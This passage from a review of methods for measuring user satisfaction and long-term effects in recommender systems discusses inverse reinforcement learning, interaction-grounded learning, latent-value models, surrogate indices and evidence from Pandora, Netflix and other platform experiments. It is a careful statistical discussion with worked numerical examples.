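### Recovering rewards from simulated users

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) doesn't require slow judgements, but in their museum study, Li and de Rijke had nothing to check the inferred rewards against. In a simulation, researchers choose the true reward themselves, so they can measure how much of it a method recovers.

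Li, Kiseleva and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Interactive Systems via Data-Driven Objectives*, simulated systems with 64 states, a quarter of which were worth 1 to the user and the rest 0. Their method infers a reward from 15,000 sessions, redesigns the system to increase that reward, lets users adapt, and then repeats. They compared sessions with an exact score, as if every user had rated the visit with perfect accuracy, to sessions with no score.

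| Possible next states after each action | Original system | Scored sessions | Unscored sessions | Unscored, 60% contrary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.92 | 4.08 | 3.86 | 3.71 |
| 8 | 1.98 | 4.21 | 4.04 | 3.41 |
| 32 | 1.50 | 4.21 | 2.45 | 1.92 |

*Average value to users in the simulations of Li and colleagues. In "contrary" sessions, users took the actions that someone with their preferences would be least likely to take.*

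With 2 possible next states, behaviour alone achieved 81% of the gain that scores made possible. With 8 it achieved 92%, but with 32 it achieved only 35%. A video app is more like the last case, because almost any video can follow any other.

Li and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the optimisation itself. After several rounds, most sessions passed through the same few states, so the logs contained less information about what users valued in other states. A product team could have the same problem if its ranking concentrates on a few kinds of video, because the next estimate would be based on less varied behaviour.

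The comparison overstates how well scores work, because real ratings are noisy. It also overstates how well IRL works. All the simulated users of a system share one reward function, and IRL assumes that people keep using a system because they get something from it, which isn't true of users who stay because of autoplay or fear of missing out.

### MTRec's "mental rewards"

Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MTRec*, applied IRL to real logs. They call a user's private reaction to an item a *mental reward*. Since the same item can please someone one day and bore them the next, they estimate a distribution of rewards instead of a single number. The method has four steps:

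1. Treat the user as the agent. The state is the user's history plus the item on the screen, and the action is a positive response, such as a click, or a negative one.
2. Train a neural network to predict ten *quantiles* of each action's long-run value, Q. Quantiles are points that mark out the range of likely values, from low to high. The training method, *quantile regression*, penalises overestimates and underestimates unequally, which pushes each output towards its own place in the range.
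3. Average the ten quantiles to get Q, and subtract the discounted value of the next state. The result is the reward r.
4. Train an ordinary recommendation model with an extra term in its loss, the quantity that training minimises:

loss = prediction error − κ · [r(positive) · F + r(negative) · (1 − F)].

F is the model's predicted probability of a positive response, and κ is the weight on the extra term. If the inferred reward for clicking is higher than the reward for skipping, training increases F. Because step 3 averages the quantiles, the recommendation model never uses the spread of the distribution.

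The main offline test used Amazon reviews of books and electronics, and models had to predict whether a customer would review a given product. Zhao and colleagues added their method to eight existing models. On average, the chance that a model ranked a positive example above a negative one rose by 0.4 percentage points for electronics and 0.7 for books. A second measure, which favours models that fit long user histories, rose much more. But a version of the method that used a single reward instead of a distribution achieved about 80% of that gain for electronics and 93% for books.

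Neither measure concerns satisfaction. People review products they hate as well as products they love. The researchers could have checked the inferred rewards against the star ratings in Amazon reviews, but they did not.

They also tested the method in Virtual Taobao, a simulator of shoppers on a Chinese retail site. Adding the mental rewards raised the click rate from 54% to 68% for one learning algorithm and from 71% to 91% for another. The rewards came from 100,000 sessions that the researchers had selected for click rates above 50%, so the increase isn't surprising.

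Two further checks are indirect. The inferred reward fell over the first ten steps of a user's history, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to fatigue. It was also low for a noticeable share of the actions people took, which they interpret as a mismatch between actions and preferences. A badly fitted model could also produce either pattern.

Finally, they ran a live A/B test on a short-video platform with tens of millions of daily users. Over seven days, average viewing time was about 7% higher than with a model trained to predict clicks. This shows that the inferred reward captured useful information that the click model missed, and that the benefit extended beyond old data. It doesn't show that the reward measures satisfaction, because the test measured only viewing. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, more moreish videos would also lengthen sessions while leaving users worse off. The test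 also doesn't show that IRL was necessary, since a model trained directly on viewing time might have done as well. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they have no systematic way to evaluate the mental rewards, and plan large human studies.

### IRL as a description of Reddit users

IRL can be useful even if nobody treats the inferred reward as a measure of wellbeing. *Behavioral Homophily in Social Media via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Schneider and Rizoiu, 2025) uses it to compare how people behave on Reddit. The study follows 662 users through 5.9 million interactions over six years. The model has 12 states, such as having just received a disagreeing reply, and six actions, such as starting a thread, replying in agreement or waiting for an answer.

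For each user, the researchers inferred a reward and computed the policy it implies, which gives the probability of each action in each state. They then sorted users with similar policies into five groups. The largest, with 263 people, mostly commented on original posts and only occasionally replied to other commenters. Another 124 people were "Disagreers", who often answered disagreement with more disagreement and rarely waited for a response. Disagreers were common in forums about news and politics, but there were none in the samples from the Minecraft and meme forums. Users of the football forum and a video game forum behaved alike although they discussed very different things.

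These findings are based on the policies, which avoids much of the ambiguity in IRL, where many different rewards can imply the same policy. But they depend on software that labelled each reply as agreeing, neutral or disagreeing. The researchers had trained it on five forums about political and social issues, so it may be less accurate on replies about football or games.

The study doesn't measure satisfaction, and some Disagreers may enjoy arguing while others regret it. If Reddit used the inferred rewards to choose what to show them, it would show both groups more to argue about.

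### Working out what feedback means

The same reaction can also mean different things from different people. One viewer skips a video because it is bad, and another because they have already seen it. *Interaction-grounded learning* treats satisfaction as hidden and tries to work out how each user expresses it. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Recommender Systems* (Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues) assumes that a user is satisfied, indifferent or dissatisfied with each item, and trains a model to predict from the user's reaction which item they saw.

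Suppose an app picks one of ten videos at random, and a user likes only one of them and always comments on that one only. Before the user reacts, each video has a 10% chance of being the one shown. A comment raises the chance for the favourite to 100%. Silence rules out the favourite and raises the chance for each of the others to only about 11%. Silence therefore carries very little information about this user's preferences compared with a comment.

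The general rule is that a user was not indifferent if their reaction makes the item more than twice as likely as before. It follows from two assumptions: users are indifferent to more than half of randomly chosen items, and each reaction reveals the user's state exactly. For a reaction that signals indifference,

P(item | reaction) = P(item) · P(indifferent | item) / P(indifferent) < 2 · P(item),

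because P(indifferent | item) is at most 1 and P(indifferent) is more than ½.

The rule can't distinguish delight from disgust, since both are rare, so it also needs an unambiguous signal, such as a dislike button. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, 2022) reports a simulation in which dissatisfied users pressed "dislike" only 20% of the time and otherwise skipped the item. The method still learned what a skip meant. In another simulation, of 100 users, half used words in the opposite sense to the other half, and the method separated the two groups.

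The team then used logs from an image recommender with hundreds of millions of users to compare the method with the company's hand-built reward. Without the dislike signal, the method increased dislikes by an estimated 34% and reduced likes by 5%. With the signal, it raised clicks by an estimated 7% and likes by 3%, but both gains were within the margin of error. The estimate for dislikes was also 7% higher, with a much wider margin.

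*Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (2024) later gave the first mathematical guarantees for learning from feedback that varies between users. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extends these guarantees to interactions with several steps, such as a chatbot conversation that the user judges only at the end.

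All these versions assume that, once we know the user, the situation and how satisfied they are, their reaction doesn't depend on the item or response they got. Clickbait violates this assumption because a striking headline attracts clicks even from people whom the article then disappoints. A click is therefore strong evidence of which item they saw, and the method can wrongly count it as satisfaction.

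### A simulator with boredom built in

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *CIRS*, combine a causal model of users with *offline reinforcement learning*, which trains a recommender without letting it practise on real people. Their causal diagram has two paths to satisfaction. One runs through the user's lasting interest in an item, and the other through overexposure to similar items:

satisfaction = interest / (1 + overexposure).

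Overexposure grows with the number of similar items the user has seen recently, and it grows faster for some users and items than others. If overexposure reaches 1, satisfaction is half the user's interest. The recommender trains on this model of users, so it learns to vary what it shows.

The evidence for the second path comes from 34 million video views by 7,176 Kuaishou users in one week of August 2020. People who had watched more videos with the same tag in the past hour watched a smaller fraction of the current video and spent less time in its comments. Gao and colleagues interpret this as falling satisfaction. But causation could run the other way, because someone who swipes quickly gets through more videos in an hour, including more with the same tag.

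The recommender was tested in Virtual Taobao and in a simulator based on a Kuaishou data set in which almost every user had watched every video. Both had an added rule that users quit when recommendations become too repetitive. Success was measured by total clicks or the total fraction of videos watched before the user quit.

In the main tests, CIRS scored higher than every alternative, including the same system without the causal part. When the researchers made the simulated users much quicker to quit, the advantage disappeared, and at the most sensitive setting CIRS did worse than simple models that don't plan ahead. Because the researchers wrote users' response to repetition into the simulator, the tests show that the recommender can learn to avoid repetition when it drives users away, but not how real users respond to it.

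### A test against people's own judgements

Hidden clicks can't test a model of satisfaction, because two models can disagree about satisfaction and still predict the same clicks. In the earlier clickbait example, a model that allows for impulse and one that ignores it would both predict 730 clip choices in 1,000 hidden cases, so they would get the same score. The difference matters in practice because, in laboratory studies cited by Maghakian and colleagues, news readers and Spotify listeners disliked half of what they clicked on.

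A more informative test would check the inferred reward against considered judgements that weren't used to infer it. The video app's team could infer a reward from its logs without using any survey answers, then find pairs of videos that the same person watched and that the inferred reward and watch time rank in opposite orders. A few days later, the team would ask that person which of the two was more worth their time. Pairs that both measures rank the same way can't show which measure is better.

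With 400 answers, the margin of error is about five percentage points. If people agree with the inferred reward in 60% of pairs, it is clearly better than watch time at identifying what they value. If they agree with it in about half, the team has gained little from IRL. The sample should include plenty of videos with very high inferred rewards, because a ranking algorithm will favour those.

Passing this test would show only that the reward predicts judgements made under the old ranking. The team would then need to assign users at random to a ranking trained on the inferred reward or one trained on watch time and, after three months, ask both groups how satisfied they are. If about 70% of users are satisfied, measuring the difference between the groups with a margin of error of one percentage point requires about 16,000 answers from each. The test with pairs takes much less work, so it makes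 sense to run it first and drop any reward that fails.

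## Observational data: estimating long-term effects from platform logs

A large platform has years of records of what its users did and when they left. Instead of waiting for a new experiment, a team could search these records for early behaviour that predicts who stays, or for users who happened to get more or less of some feature. Logs are very useful for describing in detail which behaviours go together and how habits develop over months. But they don't measure satisfaction, and users weren't randomly assigned to different amounts of a feature, so the team has to make up for both with assumptions.

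### Value as a hidden variable

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, dealt with the missing column by borrowing a method from psychology and political science. Researchers in those fields often study things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or political ideology. They assume that the hidden quantity influences many observable answers, and they infer it from the pattern of answers. Milli and colleagues treat the value of a recommendation as a hidden yes-or-no variable, V, which influences whether the user clicks, replies, lingers and so on. The system would then rank items by

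P(V = 1 | everything the user did),

instead of a sum of predicted behaviours with hand-picked weights.

They applied this to notifications that Twitter's algorithm chose to send, such as an alert that several people had liked a tweet. In their causal diagram, arrows run from V to every behaviour except looking at the notifications tab, which people open for many other reasons. Other arrows represent the app's rules, such as the rule that nobody can reply to a tweet before opening it.

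The diagram doesn't settle what V means. A hidden variable that makes people click, reply and linger could be value, but it could also be outrage or free time. The researchers therefore add an *anchor*, a behaviour whose link to value they are willing to assume. Theirs is the "See less often" button, and they assume that nobody presses it on a notification they value. They decided against using likes, because people also like tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation. The anchor has to meet three conditions:

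- Pressing the button reveals something about value, whatever else the user did.
- Pressing it doesn't cause any of the other behaviours.
- A press is equally strong evidence whether or not the user opened the notification first.

The method also needs the overall share of notifications that people value, which the researchers set at 50%, and the rate at which people open notifications they don't value. To estimate that rate, they compared the algorithm's notifications with ones Twitter had sent at random, assuming that people valued half of the algorithm's notifications and none of the random ones.

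Some invented numbers show how the rest follows. Suppose users click 20% of the algorithm's notifications and 16% of the random ones.

1. Random notifications have no value by assumption, so people click 16% of unwanted notifications. Half of the algorithm's notifications are unwanted, so unwanted notifications that people click make up 8% of the total. Since people click 20% in all, 40% of the notifications they click are unwanted and 60% are valued.
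2. Users press "See less often" on 4% of the notifications they click. All these presses fall on the unwanted 40%, so the press rate among unwanted, clicked notifications is 4/40, or 10%.
3. Users press the button on only 1% of the notifications they reply to. A reply requires a click, so the 10% press rate applies here too, and 1/10 of these notifications are unwanted. The other 90% are valued.

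The score for clicks comes entirely from the comparison in step 1 and doesn't use the button. If Twitter had trained its algorithm to attract clicks, people would click its choices more often than random ones even if they valued them no more, and the method would mistake clicks for a sign of value. Milli and colleagues acknowledge this problem and describe the step as a rough heuristic.

### What the model inferred on Twitter

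The researchers fitted the model to three days of interactions with these notifications, covering millions of users. Two simpler versions failed. One assumed that all behaviours are independent once we know whether the user values the notification, and it gave impossible probabilities, such as −119% for a click. The other included the rules of the app, but most behaviours then seemed to make it less likely that the user valued the notification. The researchers found that people often click a notification to find out whether they want it, and press "See less often" afterwards. They solved the problem by adding arrows to the model from clicking and opening to "See less often".

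| Behaviour | Without those arrows | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| Opted out of notifications | 0% | 0% |
| Clicked in the notifications tab | 32% | 65% |
| Opened from the phone's home screen | 44% | 69% |
| Spent a long time in the app afterwards | 16% | 72% |
| Watched the video | 25% | 77% |
| Stayed on the tweet for over 6 seconds | 26% | 80% |
| Clicked a link | 32% | 84% |
| Replied | 57% | 93% |
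| Stayed for over 12 seconds | 25% | 95% |
| Liked | 67% | 95% |
| Retweeted | 72% | 96% |
| Stayed for over 20 seconds | 30% | 99% |
| Quoted the tweet | 100% | 100% |

*Estimated probability that a user valued a notification, given each behaviour, from Milli and colleagues. The starting assumption is 50%.*

The model also accounts for combinations of signals that a weighted sum would miss. A long stay in the app implies a 91% chance of value if the user opened the notification from the home screen, but only 64% if the user clicked it inside the app, presumably because they were already on Twitter for another reason. A team can also refit the model when habits change. For example, watching a video probably became weaker evidence of value once Twitter's videos started playing automatically.

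Milli and colleagues did not judge their measure by engagement, because they designed it to measure value instead. They used the professional standards for psychological tests, which list five kinds of evidence. For a recommender, these cover whether the recorded behaviours are rich enough to capture value, whether people act for the reasons the model assumes, whether the behaviours relate to value as expected, whether the measure agrees with outside evidence such as surveys, and whether using it has good consequences.

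The researchers tested only the third. They expected every behaviour except opting out to raise the probability of value above 50%, and in the full model each one does. This is weak evidence, because they had revised the model after an earlier version failed the same check. The 93% for replies is also hard to accept without a survey, since the researchers note that people sometimes reply because a tweet made them angry. Even if the scores are right, they describe reactions to single notifications rather than satisfaction with Twitter.

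The video app's team could copy the method with a "Not interested" button and a small share of randomly chosen videos. They would be wise to ask a few thousand users about the same videos before trusting the result.

### Why heavy users look loyal

For an outcome three months away, teams more often fit a surrogate index to their logs. Heavy users complicate this approach because free time makes people both more active and more loyal.

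Suppose half of the video app's users have plenty of free time. They average ten sessions in their first week, and 90% of them still use the app three months later. The busy half average four sessions, and 60% stay. Within each group, an extra session raises the chance of staying by one percentage point. Between the groups, six extra sessions go with an extra 30 points, or five points per session. A regression that ignores free time blends the two slopes, weighting each by the variance in sessions that it covers. If the variance is 3 within the groups and 9 between them, the regression gives

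(3 × 1 + 9 × 5) / (3 + 9) = 4 points per session,

which is four times the true effect. If a new homepage adds half a session per user, the index predicts that retention will rise by 2 points, but it will rise by only 0.5.

Adjusting for age, device or past viewing helps only to the extent that these reflect free time. In the workshop Sigerson and colleagues summarise, participants from media platforms doubted that anyone could fully remove the confounding between short-term and long-term engagement.

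### Checking the logs against an experiment at Pandora

Analysts rarely find out how wrong an estimate from logs is, because they have nothing to compare it with. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) provides a very good comparison from an experiment at Pandora, an American internet radio service. Between June 2014 and April 2016, Pandora varied the number of advertisements across almost 35 million listeners. It assigned about 1.8 million people to each of nine groups, which combined three, four or six ad breaks an hour with an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 ads per break. Another 18 million people stayed on the usual schedule as a control group.

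Pandora sometimes had no suitable ad to play, so the groups actually heard between 2.7 and 5.0 ads an hour. The researchers compared group averages, which differ only because of the random assignment. Each extra ad per hour reduced listening in the final month by 2.1%, with a margin of error of 0.2 points. This effect took 12 to 15 months to develop fully, and an experiment of a month or two would have found about a third of it. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports that in a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users, the effect on listening also took over a year to stabilise.

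Goli and colleagues then acted as if they had only logs. They took the control group, in which the number of ads still varied with advertisers' demand, and tried four standard methods:

- a simple regression, which compares listeners who heard more ads with those who heard fewer
- a regression that also adjusts for age, postcode and earlier listening
- an instrument, the average number of ads for each age group in each region, which should reflect what advertisers want and not how much any one person listens
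- a comparison of the same listeners before the experiment and in its final month.

| Method | Hours listened | Days active |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised experiment | −2.1% | −1.9% |
| Simple regression | −3.5% | −1.1% |
| Regression with adjustments | −6.3% | −4.2% |
| Instrument | −11.5% | −8.9% |
| Same listeners over time | −6.6% | −2.4% |

*Estimated effect of one extra ad per hour, from Goli and colleagues. For the listeners in the last row, the experiment gives −2.3% and −2.1%.*

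All four methods overestimated the effect on hours, by factors of 1.7 to 5.5. One likely reason is that advertisers limit how often a person hears the same ad, so people who listen all day run out of ads. Long listening then lowers the number of ads per hour, and this appears in a regression as an effect of ads on listening.

The more careful methods did worse than the simplest one. Adjustments can remove harmless variation along with variation that biases the estimate, and an analyst can't tell from the logs whether this has happened. The instrument easily passed the usual strength test, but people of the same age probably have different listening habits in different regions. An analyst without the experiment would have seen the estimate grow with each refinement and might well have trusted the largest one.

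Some estimates had the wrong sign. In the experiment, each extra ad per hour raised the share of listeners with a paid, ad-free subscription by 0.145 percentage points. The adjusted regression estimated a fall of the same size. That fall seemed plausible, since people who enjoy the free service less might be less inclined to pay for more of it. The simple regression also suggested that breaks with two ads made people listen more, when they actually made people listen less.

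Each extra ad also raised the share of people who stopped listening altogether by 0.34 points. Other listeners apparently subscribed to avoid the ads, so a company that treated subscriptions as a sign of satisfaction would have wrongly concluded that more ads made listeners more satisfied.

The Pandora study tested estimates of a treatment's effect made directly from logs. A surrogate index instead uses logs to estimate how early behaviour relates to later outcomes, so its errors may be larger or smaller than those in the Pandora study. But it is exposed to the same kind of confounding, and Sigerson and colleagues cite the Pandora results as a reason to expect bias in such indices.

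### Many noisy measurements

Unlike free time, noise in the surrogates biases estimates towards zero. Adding measurements can reduce this bias (see the theory section). Lal and colleagues also studied how best to combine the measurements, since a platform may have hundreds.

A common shortcut is to keep only the few measures that best predict the long-term outcome. Lal and colleagues compared this with three alternatives. *Ridge regression* keeps every measure but penalises large weights, *lasso* applies a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero, and *partial least squares* first condenses the measures into a few combinations that correlate with the outcome. They simulated 5,000 users with five hidden surrogates, such as how a customer feels about quality or price, and several noisy measures of each. Ridge regression and partial least squares did best, with lasso close behind. Keeping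 the top ten measures did worst, and its errors grew as more measures became available, because some of them predicted the outcome by chance.

The penalty in ridge regression has a cost, because its strength, λ, adds to the noise term in the theory section's formula. In the simplest case, the method recovers a fraction

c·σ_S² / (c·σ_S² + σ_E² + λ)

of the true effect, where c reflects the number of measures per hidden surrogate, and σ_S² and σ_E² are again the variances of the surrogate and the noise. In the earlier example, ten measures recovered 71% of the effect, and a penalty of twice the surrogate's variance lowers this to 63%. A penalty is still worthwhile if it makes the weights stable enough, and the researchers recommend choosing its strength by testing predictions on held-out data.

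The researchers also tried the method on the GAIN job-training programme, predicting employment in the ninth year. Adding earnings and welfare receipt to past employment brought the ridge estimates closer to the truth but didn't improve those from ordinary regression. However, these forecasts used four to eight years of data, far more than most product teams have.

The approach suits a team with many overlapping metrics that reflect a few underlying attitudes. New measures help most when they cover an attitude that the existing ones capture poorly. Another version of watch time would therefore add little to the video app's index, while a count of muted notifications might add a lot. The approach does not remove the confounding by free time.

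### Why the intervals are too narrow

As in the job-training test, replacing real outcomes with predictions makes an index's estimates look very precise. In the example with busy and free users, 75% of people stay overall, and the number of sessions explains about 10% of the variation in who stays. Suppose the team tests the new homepage on 10,000 users and compares them with 10,000 others. If it waits three months and measures retention, the margin of error is

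1.96 × √(2 × 0.75 × 0.25 / 10,000) ≈ 1.2 percentage points.

With the index, the margin of error is only about 0.4 points, so the team would report a gain of between 1.6 and 2.4 points when the true gain is 0.5. The interval allows for chance differences between the two groups but not for the inflated slope. A larger experiment would narrow the interval, but it would still be centred on about 2 points.

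Many intervals also ignore uncertainty in the index's weights. Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, tested the effect of this in a simulation modelled on data from the advertising company Criteo. The 95% intervals contained the true effect only 70% of the time, and allowing for uncertainty in the weights restored coverage to 95%. Lal and colleagues' formula does allow for this uncertainty, but their interval is for the effect after shrinkage, so it can still miss the true effect. Participants in the industry workshop also worried that trust suffers badly when a very precise forecast turns out to be wrong.

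### When some long-term outcomes are already known

Users usually join an experiment over several weeks, so when a team wants to decide, it may know the long-term outcome for those who joined first and have only early behaviour for everyone else. Chen compared seven ways of using such data across eleven types of simulation, including several in which the surrogates fail.

The main rival to the surrogate index is a version of *prediction-powered inference* called PPI++. It starts from the users whose outcomes are known and uses predictions only to reduce noise:

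estimate = effect among known outcomes + λ × (predicted effect among all users − predicted effect among users with known outcomes).

The weight λ (unrelated to the ridge penalty) depends on how good the predictions are. If they are all wrong in the same way, the error appears in both terms in the brackets and cancels. With λ = 0, the method ignores the predictions.

In simulations with 10,000 users, 20% of them with known outcomes, the index was a better choice than PPI++ as long as treatment worked only through the surrogate. The index's typical error was about a third of the error from using the known outcomes alone, while PPI++'s was more than two thirds. But when a fifth of the effect bypassed the surrogate, the index's 95% intervals contained the true effect only 68% of the time, and when three fifths did, they never contained it. PPI++'s intervals contained it about 95% of the time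 throughout. The index was also unreliable when fitted to older data. If the surrogate's effect on the outcome had grown from 0.5 to 0.7 since the fitting, the index's intervals contained the true effect 31% of the time.

A large gap between the two estimates suggests that the index is wrong, but a small gap is only weak evidence that it is right. With 10,000 users, if between 9% and 37% of the effect bypasses the surrogate, the index's intervals are unreliable and a test of the gap usually misses the problem. With 100,000 users, the range is 3% to 16%. More data makes smaller violations detectable, but it also narrows the intervals, so smaller violations are enough to make them unreliable. Chen found the same problem in real data from a retailer's email campaign with 64,000 customers. The index was off by 25% and its intervals contained the true effect 7% of the time, yet the test detected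 the problem in only 11% of trials.

Chen recommends choosing PPI++ as the main analysis before the experiment starts and using the index as a secondary check. This applies when the known outcomes come from a random sample of users and there are enough of them. In a sample of 30,000 Criteo users, where purchases were rare, the PPI++ intervals contained the true value only 85% of the time. The method can also fail if the treatment's effect changes during enrolment, because the first users to join then differ from the rest. In a simulated six-week experiment, PPI++ reached a given precision only about half a week sooner than the known outcomes alone, while a valid index reached it three and a half weeks sooner.

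The same method works when an outcome is expensive to measure rather than slow to appear, so the video app's team could combine its satisfaction survey with its logs. The gain would probably be small. If the predictions explain 10% of the variation in satisfaction and few users have answered, the margin of error is multiplied by √0.9, falling from 4 points to 3.8. People who answer surveys also aren't a random sample of users.

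Users who quit the app create a further problem, because they can't answer a survey inside it. A ranking that drives unhappy people away could raise average satisfaction among those who remain. For such cases, Chen advises defining the outcome for everyone in the experiment. The team could measure the share of all its original users who still use the app and are satisfied.

### When a biased index still leads to the right decision

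A team deciding whether to launch a change often needs to know only whether its effect is positive. The index in the earlier example overstates the effect of sessions by a factor of four, but it still rises with every change that adds sessions and falls with every change that removes them. If changes affect retention only through sessions, launch decisions based on the index will be correct.

Precision can matter more than bias when experiments are small. Chen simulated a company that runs 200 experiments with 500 to 5,000 users each and launches any change with a statistically significant gain. In 30% of the experiments, part of the effect bypassed the surrogate without reversing its direction. Relying on the known outcomes alone lost 77% of the gains that perfect decisions would have achieved, PPI++ lost 66% and the surrogate index lost 40%. A crude forecast from a single surrogate lost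 only 35%. The first two methods are unbiased, but they lost more because they were too noisy to detect most of the good changes.

Limited experience in industry supports the same conclusion. Sigerson and colleagues report that two organisations compared launch decisions based on indices fitted to logs with decisions based on the long-term outcome, and found that they largely agreed. But most platforms run so few long experiments that a check like this could easily miss a serious failure.

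A biased index can predict a gain from a change that does harm when the change has both good and bad effects, because the bias may differ between them. Suppose more frequent notifications raise retention by 0.5 points by adding sessions, but lower it by 1 point by annoying people. If the index measures the annoyance correctly but overstates the benefit of sessions fourfold, it predicts a gain of 2 − 1 = 1 point, when retention will actually fall by 0.5 points. At Pandora, estimates from the logs got the direction of ads' effect on listening right but exaggerated its size, so a manager who relied on them might have played fewer ads than the company's goals called for.

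## Controlled experiments: how well short-term results predict long-term ones

Random assignment removes the confounding that distorts estimates from logs, but most A/B tests end within two weeks. To find out what it misses by stopping this early, a company can let some tests run longer and compare the early results with the later ones.

### Two weeks against two months at Netflix

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, compared short-term results with long-term ones in tests of Netflix's personalisation algorithms. The tests included 1,098 *arms*, altered versions of the product that Netflix tested against the existing one. The researchers knew each arm's effect over 63 days and worked out what Netflix would have concluded after 14 days.

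They used an *autosurrogate*, the short-term version of the long-term metric itself. The long-term metric was a daily measurement for each member, averaged over 63 days, and the index predicted it from the first 14 daily values:

predicted average = b₀ + b₁·Y₁ + b₂·Y₂ + … + b₁₄·Y₁₄.

Y₁ is the first day's value, and the weights b come from a regression, which the researchers fitted either on the same members' behaviour before the test or on another test in the same area of the product. On average, neither version overestimated or underestimated the 63-day effect. However, *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) compared surrogate estimates with the results of nine long randomised trials in development economics and found that the estimates tended to be too low.

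As noted in the theory section, launch decisions after two weeks and after two months agreed 95% of the time, assuming Netflix launches every arm with a significantly positive effect. Of the arms Netflix would have launched based on the index, 79% also passed the two-month test (*precision*). Of the arms that passed the two-month test, Netflix would have launched 65% based on the index (*recall*).

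These figures imply that roughly 96 of every 1,000 arms passed the two-month test. A company using the index would launch 62 of those, miss 34 and launch 17 that failed, which makes 51 disagreements. A company that never launched anything would have matched about 90% of the two-month decisions, so precision and recall are more informative than the 95% agreement rate. The index would not have led to the launch of any arm whose two-month effect was significantly negative, which is more reassuring than the agreement rate.

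Missing a third of the good changes may be acceptable if tests run faster. Netflix would need about 53% more tests to make up for the missed changes, and switching to two-week tests could let it run up to four times as many. This argument depends on the extra ideas being as good as the current ones, their gains adding up, and the extra tests requiring few resources.

### Why a simple autosurrogate is hard to beat

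The first 14 days make up 22% of Netflix's 63-day average, so the early data are part of the outcome they are used to predict, as in the job-training test. Short-term and long-term results also already agree so closely that a more elaborate index could improve the prediction only slightly.

Some of the agreement between short-term and long-term results is due to chance, however. If the treatment group happens to contain more heavy viewers, its results will look good after both two weeks and two months, so the two measurements agree with each other more than either agrees with the true effect. *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) shows how large this distortion can be at Zalando, an online retailer. The measured payoff of launch decisions was 0.562 on the same customers whose results had prompted the decisions, but 0.249 on different customers in the same experiments.

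Autosurrogates also have limits, and Sigerson and colleagues list several cases where a more complex index may do better. The share of people who use a product each month has no obvious one-week version. Travel bookings are so infrequent that a short test records few of them. Early revenue can be misleading if raising it reduces engagement, and past patterns may not apply to a completely new product.

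Satisfaction is another difficult case because the autosurrogate for satisfaction after three months is satisfaction after a week or two, which also requires a survey. The Netflix result doesn't show that watch time would work as a substitute, since watch time is a different kind of measure.

### When the effect changes sign

In a few documented cases, the early result pointed in the wrong direction.

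| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent people only the most relevant notifications | Time spent fell | After a year, it was higher than in the control group |
| Facebook removed some quality signals from its ranking | After a month, users saw about 0.4% more posts | After two years, they were less active overall |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5% | After three months, it was higher than in the holdout |
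| Bing deliberately showed less relevant search results | People put more effort into refining their searches | They gradually came back less often |

Song, Shi and Fu described the Bing experiment in a 2013 conference paper, but for the other cases outsiders have to rely on company accounts and leaks. Cunningham and colleagues trace the one-month result of Facebook's ranking experiment to a 2019 internal document and the two-year result to a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz. The YouTube figures come from Cristos Goodrow, who worked there, as quoted in a book by the investor John Doerr.

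In all four cases, the change affected how much users trusted the product or how much it annoyed them, and these reactions take time to develop as users learn how the product now behaves. The early measure also counted activity that was of little benefit to users. For example, someone who has to rephrase a search three times is more active than someone who finds the answer at once.

A simple model with invented numbers shows how slow learning can produce a reversal. Suppose sending fewer notifications immediately cuts time spent by 2%, because the app prompts people less often. As people come to trust the remaining notifications, they gradually spend up to 3% more time:

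effect after t months = −2 + 3·(1 − e^(−t/6)).

The effect is −1.8% after two weeks and −1.1% after two months, reaches zero after six and a half months, and is +0.6% after a year. Decisions made at two weeks and two months agree but are both wrong, so agreement like that at Netflix can't rule out slow reversals.

Facebook's data scientists found their reversal only because they continued a test that was going badly. They had a hunch that more satisfied users would eventually use Facebook more, according to their account, quoted in the blog post *Notifications* (2023). They report that both satisfaction and use increased. This is the only one of the four cases with a reported gain in satisfaction.

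Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) describes a similar change. Instagram sent fewer, more varied notifications, and people clicked on a larger share of them. This is weaker evidence, because removing notifications that people ignore raises the click rate automatically. If someone opens one notification in ten and Instagram drops five of the other nine, the click rate doubles from 10% to 20%, although the person opens no more than before.

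### How common are reversals?

The fullest account of industry experience comes from a workshop that Sigerson and colleagues organised and wrote up in August 2026. Its 26 participants, from 15 platforms and four universities, spent a day discussing propositions that the organisers had drafted. Their standard problem was to use seven days of engagement data to predict how a ranking change would affect the number of daily users six months later.

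Most participants thought that reversals were rare, and that published work exaggerates how common they are because they make interesting papers. Microsoft researchers reported in 2012 that they could not find one experiment in which a significant effect had later become significant in the opposite direction. The participants expected reversals mainly in changes to content quality signals, games that push players too hard to spend money, and some pricing tests.

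Changes in the size of an effect are more common. In a test at Pinterest, badges raised daily use by 7% at first but by only 2.5% in the long run. Effects can also grow. On social media, a ranking change takes about a month to reach half its final effect on daily users. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, a two-week test captures only 28% of it.

Participants disagreed about *novelty effects*, which are early reactions that fade as people get used to a change. One platform discards the first few days of data to exclude these effects, while other participants thought novelty seldom changes a decision.

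The belief that reversals are rare also depends on which tests companies run for a long time. Teams usually stop a test early if its effect is very large, good or bad. Long holdouts are expensive, so companies tend to reserve them for their most important changes. Experts sometimes continue a test because of information that isn't in the metrics, as Facebook's data scientists did.

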